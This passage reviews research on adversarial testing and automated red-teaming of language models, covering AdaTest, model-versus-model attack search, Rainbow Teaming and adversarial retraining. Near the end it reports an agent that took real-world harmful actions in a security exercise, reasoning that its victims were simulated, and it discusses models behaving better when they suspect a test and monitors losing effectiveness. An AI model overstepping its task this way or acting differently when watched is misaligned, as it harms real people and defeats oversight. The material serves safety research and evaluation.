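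A case study gives better evidence about ordinary inputs, because its test data wasn't written to make the model fail. A company team was building a model to find tasks in emails and meeting notes, and had already used CheckList and GPT-3 to improve it. Two members then tested it with AdaTest for an hour, and one spent about three hours on repairs. After they taught the model that "the experiment will be run next week" is a task, it also labeled "the event will be attended by the dean" as a task, an error that the next round of testing exposed. On two new datasets from sources the team hadn't trained on, F1 was 77.3 and 76.5 with AdaTest's examples, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 with the team's earlier GPT-3 examples and 51.4 and 54.4 without either set. Although this was only one team, and it knew its model's weaknesses better by the time it tried AdaTest, the gains are large.

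### Repairing a topic instead of a single error

AdaTest's topics encourage developers to repair related failures together. In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue for this using the example of a driving system that was in a fatal crash with a parked fire engine in 2023 and another crash with a parked school bus in 2025. Fixing the fire engine case apparently hadn't taught the system about service vehicles stopped near pedestrians.

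They compare the two strategies in a simple model with M faulty situations in K equal groups, one of which turns up at random in each round. The expected number of rounds until everything works is

- (M / p) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M) when developers fix one situation at a time
- (K / q) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) when they fix a whole group

where p and q are the chances that a repair works. With 100 situations in ten groups, p = 0.8 and q = 0.4, that is about 648 rounds against 73, even though group repairs fail more often. The calculation assumes that developers can identify the groups and that no repair breaks anything else, and the immigration example shows how easily the second assumption fails.

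Later papers address some of AdaTest's gaps. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) deals with interference between repairs to different topics. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes AdaTest++, which displays topics as a tree, suggests new topics separately and lets testers answer "not sure". *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) applies the method to images, where fine-tuning on the failures improved accuracy on the affected topics.

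### People and language models testing together in 2026

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people look for harmful or misleading answers from AI shopping assistants. Each person worked both with and without AI agents that suggested attacks, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With the agents, the average share of attacks that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks.

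They also tended to accept the agents' judgements and reports with little change. This is worrying for a method like AdaTest, where the person's main job is to reject bad tests. A tester who had accepted "I am tired of being silenced" as a neutral statement would have trained the model to make a new error. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners, who wanted to know what the testers had covered and whether an attack still worked after a repair. The study didn't include any repairs.

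*Beyond Automation* (2026) found a similar increase in a related experiment on software security. The 20 people who could use a language model found an average of 9.4 serious flaws, compared with 4.1 for 20 matched people without one. In total, the assisted group found 104 distinct flaws and the unassisted group found 62, but the unassisted group found some serious flaws that the assisted group missed. If the same is true of testing AI models, developers who give most testers a language model should still have a few work without one.

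## Language models that search for failures in other models

AdaTest used a language model to suggest tests, but a person still decided which ones exposed real failures. If a model makes that decision as well, the search can run for thousands of steps without anybody watching. Most systems of this kind repeat the same loop:

1. An attacking model writes inputs.
2. The target, which is the model under test, answers them.
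3. A judge, usually a third model, decides which answers are failures.
4. The program keeps a varied set of the inputs that worked and uses them to write new ones.
5. Developers fine-tune the target on those inputs, paired with better answers, and search again.

The judge is the hardest part to automate, because it has to replace the people who checked each attack. Ziegler and colleagues' attempt to automate the attacks on their injury filter failed at this step.

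### Half a million questions for one chatbot

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), in which DeepMind researchers tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave Gopher the start of a numbered list of questions to ask someone and let it continue. It wrote 500,000 different questions, and the chatbot answered them all. A smaller version of Gopher, trained to recognise offensive replies, flagged 18,444 of the answers, or 3.7%.

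Only 2.3% of the language model's questions were offensive, compared with 36% of the questions that paid human attackers wrote for an earlier dataset. The automated search therefore found more of the failures that a polite user might run into, and Perez and colleagues concluded that automated and human testing complement each other.

They then tried to raise the success rate. One method put five earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to

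e^(r/T)

where r is the classifier's estimate that the answer was offensive and T was set at 0.1. A question with r = 0.9 was thus e⁸, or about 3,000, times as likely to serve as an example as one with r = 0.1. The new questions drew offensive replies more often and were about as varied as before.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the attacker for each offensive reply, succeeded far more often but produced less varied questions. In the most successful version, over 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of all the questions contained the same word because the attacker was mostly rephrasing one successful question. A stronger penalty for departing from the original model's writing made the questions somewhat more varied but reduced the number of successes.

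A search that finds no failures still gives evidence about how rare they are. If none of the 500,000 answers had been offensive, a standard rule of thumb would put the true rate below 3 in 500,000 with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to the kind of questions Gopher generates when it continues a list, and only if the classifier made no mistakes.

Perez and colleagues suggested ways to retrain the chatbot on the failures, including training the attacker and the target together, but did not retrain it.

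### A grid of trivia questions

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, dealt with the narrowing by making variety part of the search. Their program's archive is a grid in which each cell holds the best input found so far for one combination of features. They used it mainly to look for unsafe answers, but the version for trivia questions is the easiest to follow. The three dimensions of its grid are topic, question word and question length. The target was the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 chat model.

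Suppose the program draws a short history question from the archive, "Who built the Colosseum?", and picks the cell for long "when" questions about music. The attacking model, which they call the mutator, changes one feature at a time:

- The topic: "Who wrote *The Magic Flute*?"
- The question word: "When did Mozart write *The Magic Flute*?"
- The length: "When did Mozart finish *The Magic Flute*, the opera he wrote in the last year of his life?"

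The target and an "oracle", the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, both answer the new question. The judge compares their answers to estimate whether the smaller target model got it wrong. The new question replaces the one already in the cell if it does better.

The program chooses the cell before the mutator writes anything, and it favours cells that are empty or hold weak questions. Otherwise the mutator might ignore whole categories or keep improving cells that already have a good question.

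For comparison, the researchers ran a search that wrote every question from scratch. It filled 90% of the cells, compared with 97% for the full method, and left gaps mainly among the short questions. Its questions were also more alike and less successful, with an average score of 0.79 against 0.91. Reusing old questions probably helps because a question that works in one cell is often a few changes away from one that works in another.

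The grid guarantees variety only in the features it includes. An attacker can still fill many cells with nearly the same text, so in the search for unsafe answers the program also discarded any rewrite that was too close to its parent. A very high success rate can be a sign of repetition. Without this filter, the share of successful inputs rose from 92% to 99%, but their self-BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences they share, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

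Another weakness of the trivia search is that it uses the larger model's answers as the answer key. Mistakes that both models make will usually go unnoticed, and two models from the same family are likely to share some. If the larger model is wrong and the smaller one is right, the search may record a false failure. The approach also needs a model that is clearly better than the target, which a developer doesn't have when testing its strongest model.

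### Retraining, then searching again

Samvelyan and colleagues tested retraining a model to refuse inputs found by searching for unsafe answers. Each search produced 100 inputs, one for each combination of ten kinds of harm and ten styles of request. They ran 15 searches against the smaller Llama 2 model, trained it to refuse the inputs from 12 of them, and held out the remaining 300 inputs. The larger model wrote the refusals used for training.

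| Test of Llama 2 7B | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to held-out inputs | 92% | 0.3% |
| Unsafe answers found by a different search method | 14% | 0% |
| Unsafe answers found by a new search with the same method | 92% | 39% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 41.2% | 40.5% |

The first row is an in-distribution test because the held-out inputs came from searches against the old model. The new search could adapt to the retrained model, and 39% of the inputs in its grid worked. That is a large improvement, but 39% is still far higher than the 0.3% on the held-out inputs. Bartolo and colleagues had found the same kind of mismatch between a fixed adversarial test and fresh human attackers.

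Scores on both tests of general ability fell by less than a point. The average helpfulness score, as rated by a separate model, fell from 0.518 to 0.513. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to training only on adversarial inputs and expect that mixing in ordinary requests would prevent it. None of these tests specifically checks whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

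They also expected further rounds to lower the 39%, but ran only one. According to Samvelyan's *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), Meta used the method to help test and improve the safety of Llama 3. When Samvelyan and colleagues searched for failures in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for their paper, about 92% of the inputs in the final grid worked, the same as for Llama 2. It's unclear how much the Llama 3 model had been trained on inputs found this way.

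A later experiment is a starker example of a misleading fixed test. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting*, Morasso, Hameed and colleagues (2026) had an attacking model write requests from the points of view of many imagined users. They fine-tuned three small models on 300 of the successful requests, then tested them on 400 harmful and 400 ordinary requests from other datasets. The models recognised 26% to 36% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning and 96% to 100% afterwards.

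By that test, the researchers had repaired all three. But they also ran the search again on each retrained model:

- For IBM's Granite 3.3 8B, the share of harmful goals that the search achieved fell from 100% to between 34% and 76%, depending on which model was attacking. In the best case, the average number of queries per goal rose from 85 to 433.
- For Qwen 3.5 9B, it fell by 30 to 77 percentage points.
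- For Llama 3.1 8B, it hardly fell, although the search needed two to four times as many queries.

Llama did about as well as the others on the fixed test but was still nearly as easy for a more patient attacker to attack. The models needlessly refused few ordinary requests. The reported precision of 94% to 97% implies that each model wrongly refused roughly 12 to 26 of the 400. These were everyday instructions, however, and the models would probably have wrongly refused a larger share of harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

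### Training the attacker and the target together

When developers alternate between searching for failures and retraining, the attacker faces a fixed target for long stretches and tends to settle on one type of attack. Joint training, which Perez and colleagues had proposed, instead updates the attacker and defender together. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), a single language model plays both roles, first writing an attack and then responding to it as the defender.

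The researchers compared attacks from self-play with those from a model trained only to attack, starting both from the same 1,000 requests. The attack-only model produced varied attacks at first but converged on a few themes, whatever request it started from. The self-play attacks continued to cover many subjects. OpenAI found that varied defenders had a similar effect in its work with GPT-Red.

In Tava's less encouraging experiment, retraining the target only delayed the loss of variety, perhaps because old attacks kept working. Joint training should soon make a successful attack ineffective.

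When one model plays both roles, the attacker has much of the same information as the target, including private details the target may have memorised. Perez and colleagues had already noticed this advantage when they used Gopher to question a Gopher chatbot. But the two roles probably share blind spots as well. If the model can't recognise a request as harmful when defending, it may never produce that request when attacking. Varied attacks also don't show that the trained defender is safer with real users, which would take a test that neither role helped write.

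### From training attacks to other requests

A model can learn to refuse elaborate attacks and still comply when somebody rewords the same request in a simple way. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this to what adversarial training tries to minimise. Ideally that would be

R(θ) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where x is a prompt, y is a response, θ stands for the model's parameters, and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model behaves. The term δ is a change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The formula takes the worst change for each prompt and averages the result over all the prompts that people might write.

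Developers have only a sample of prompts and can miss a model's failures in two ways. They may not find the worst δ for a prompt, or their sample may leave out whole kinds of prompt. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods focused on the first problem and neglected the second.

Their own method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document instead of only continuing it, so it can take a harmful response and generate prompts that might have led to it. The researchers generated 1,000 prompts for each of 100 kinds of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best for each kind. They then trained the target on these 1,600 prompts while searching for the worst δ for each one, and used ordinary conversations to keep the target's other behaviour close to the original.

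A theorem in the paper shows that the risk measured on generated prompts differs from the true risk by at most 2Mε, where M is the largest possible loss and ε is the average distance between the generated prompts and real ones. With M = 1 and ε = 0.05, the difference is at most 0.1. A better generator should help because the bound shrinks as ε does, but nobody can calculate the bound for a real system, because ε depends on the unknown distribution of everything people might write.

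Hu and colleagues tested the models with five automated attacks on 100 harmful behaviours. In the table, CAT is the earlier method, which searches only for the worst δ, and MixAT combines that search with one for hostile text.

| Model and training | Success of the diffusion attack | Success of the best other attack | Behaviours that any attack elicited | Compliance on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
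| Llama 3 8B, original | 98% | 99% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 88% | 13% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT | 77% | 4% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, generated prompts only | 23% | 88% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 32% | 8% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, original | 99% | 98% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, MixAT | 75% | 5% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, DAT | 14% | 5% | 18% | 46.4% |

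On Llama, at least one of the five attacks elicited 36% of the behaviours from the model trained with DAT, compared with 77% for the next-best method (lower is better). Nearly all of this lead comes from the diffusion attack, which uses the same technique that produced DAT's training prompts. The earlier methods did about as well against the other four attacks. The test covered different behaviours from the training data, so the model hadn't simply memorised them, but it was still closer to a test on familiar attacks than the overall figure implies. Requests from real users would be a better check on whether the gap has closed.

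The experiments support the argument about coverage. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour instead of only the single most effective one, the diffusion attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. The prompts' quality mattered even more than their number, since training on the 16 least effective prompts left the success rate at 61%. Successful attacks were therefore much better training data than failed ones, the reverse of what Kaushik and colleagues found for question answering. However, Hu and colleagues measured resistance to attack, while Kaushik's team saw the harm on ordinary questions.

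The main side effect, shown in the last column of the table, is that the models needlessly refuse more safe requests. XSTest measures this with safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Llama's compliance with them fell from 66% to 46% with DAT, and Qwen's fell from 75% to 46%. Llama's compliance fell by the same amount with CAT, so the generated prompts didn't cause the drop. Similarly, Dinan and colleagues' retrained classifier flagged more harmless comments. Developers can tune DAT to refuse less, but when compliance came close to the original model's, DAT was only about as robust as the earlier methods.

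General knowledge declined much less. Llama's MMLU score didn't fall, and Qwen's fell from 78.9% to 77.3%, although Qwen lost 3.5 points on a set of difficult science questions. A developer who measured side effects only with knowledge tests would have missed most of the damage.

### What the judge gets wrong

All of these success rates depend on an automated judge. Suppose that 3% of 500,000 answers are offensive, and that a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 13,500 offensive answers and 4,850 harmless ones. The total, 18,350, is close to the number in the Gopher experiment, but more than a quarter of the flagged answers would be harmless, and the classifier would miss 1,500 offensive ones. The actual error rates may have been higher or lower. Perez and colleagues recommend having people or other classifiers check the flagged answers, and lowering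 the threshold for flagging if missed failures are the bigger worry.

False positives do more harm once they enter the training data, because the developer then trains the target model to refuse requests it had handled properly. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts can produce more false positives over time as it shifts towards inputs that the judge gets wrong. Samvelyan and colleagues tried to limit this by having the judge compare two answers instead of scoring each one, because language models agree with people more often on comparisons than on scores.

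On 100 of their examples, two people agreed about whether an answer was unsafe 83% of the time. The automated judges agreed with people nearly as often, GPT-4 81% of the time and Llama Guard, a model built for this purpose, 78%. In a related search for help with cyberattacks, an automated test counted every find as a success, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94% of them, depending on the target.

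Morasso and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 between their judge and one person. This measure corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from guessing. If each had called half the answers harmful, p_e would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.65 would mean that they agreed on 82.5% of them. That is good enough to show that attack success fell from 100% to 34%, but a difference of a few points between two methods could come entirely from the judge.

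Agents are harder to judge because they carry out a long series of actions instead of giving one answer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built an automated monitor to detect agents cheating on its tests. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cases that people had found by hand. It still treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

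### An agent's failure and its developer's response

Developers' own documents describe parts of this loop for agents, but they seldom give before-and-after numbers as the academic experiments do. The best-documented recent case began in the summer of 2026, when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

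Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. If a repaired model completed 43 similar runs without a failure, chance would be very unlikely to explain the result, but the model's true failure rate could still be as high as 7%.

Both organisations then studied the failure and published their findings on the same day in October. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the exercise as a simulation at AISI and ran Mythos 5 and other models through it. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it stated that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though to a lesser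 degree.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model that either organisation tested, and newer models behaved better in the retest. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were more aware of being tested. The case therefore shows that the failure became rarer in tests of this kind, but not that a repair held against new attempts.

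Part of the difficulty is that a safe retest can't reproduce the original conditions. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, so the later runs took place in simulations, which give the model more reason to suspect a test.

The loop can also contain faults. In a risk report on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, Anthropic disclosed that it had found errors in its training, monitoring and evaluation during development. It didn't consider them a significant risk for a model of that ability, but wrote that the same standard of care would be insufficient for more capable models.

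### Models that recognise a test

Current models can often distinguish a test from real use, which Jia and Liang's question-answering model could not do. This adds a problem that did not arise in any of the experiments of 2019 to 2022.

Noticing a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and in 1% of those it suspects are tests, and that it suspects 90% of tests. Its failure rate in testing would be

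0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

or about a seventh of its rate in real use. Retraining could produce this pattern by accident. If developers train a model on failures from artificial tests, it may learn to behave well in situations that look like those tests, much as Ziegler's filter may have learned the style of its attackers.

Nobody knows how much evaluation awareness affects the behaviour of current models. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it has an effect by having an automated investigator examine a model's internal activity during behavioural audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a successor to Mythos 5, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave almost no estimate of how the awareness changed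 behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave more carefully, but Mythos 5 often decided that its victims were simulated and attacked them anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. A passing result deserves more caution, particularly if the model noticed the test.

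One response is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool, based on the open-source testing program Petri, that imitates the settings in which people use a model in the real world. Another is to watch agents while they work, usually by having a second model read their actions and written reasoning. This catches failures that no test provoked, but it relies on the reasoning being informative. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), tests before release indicate that several properties that make it possible to monitor models are getting weaker.
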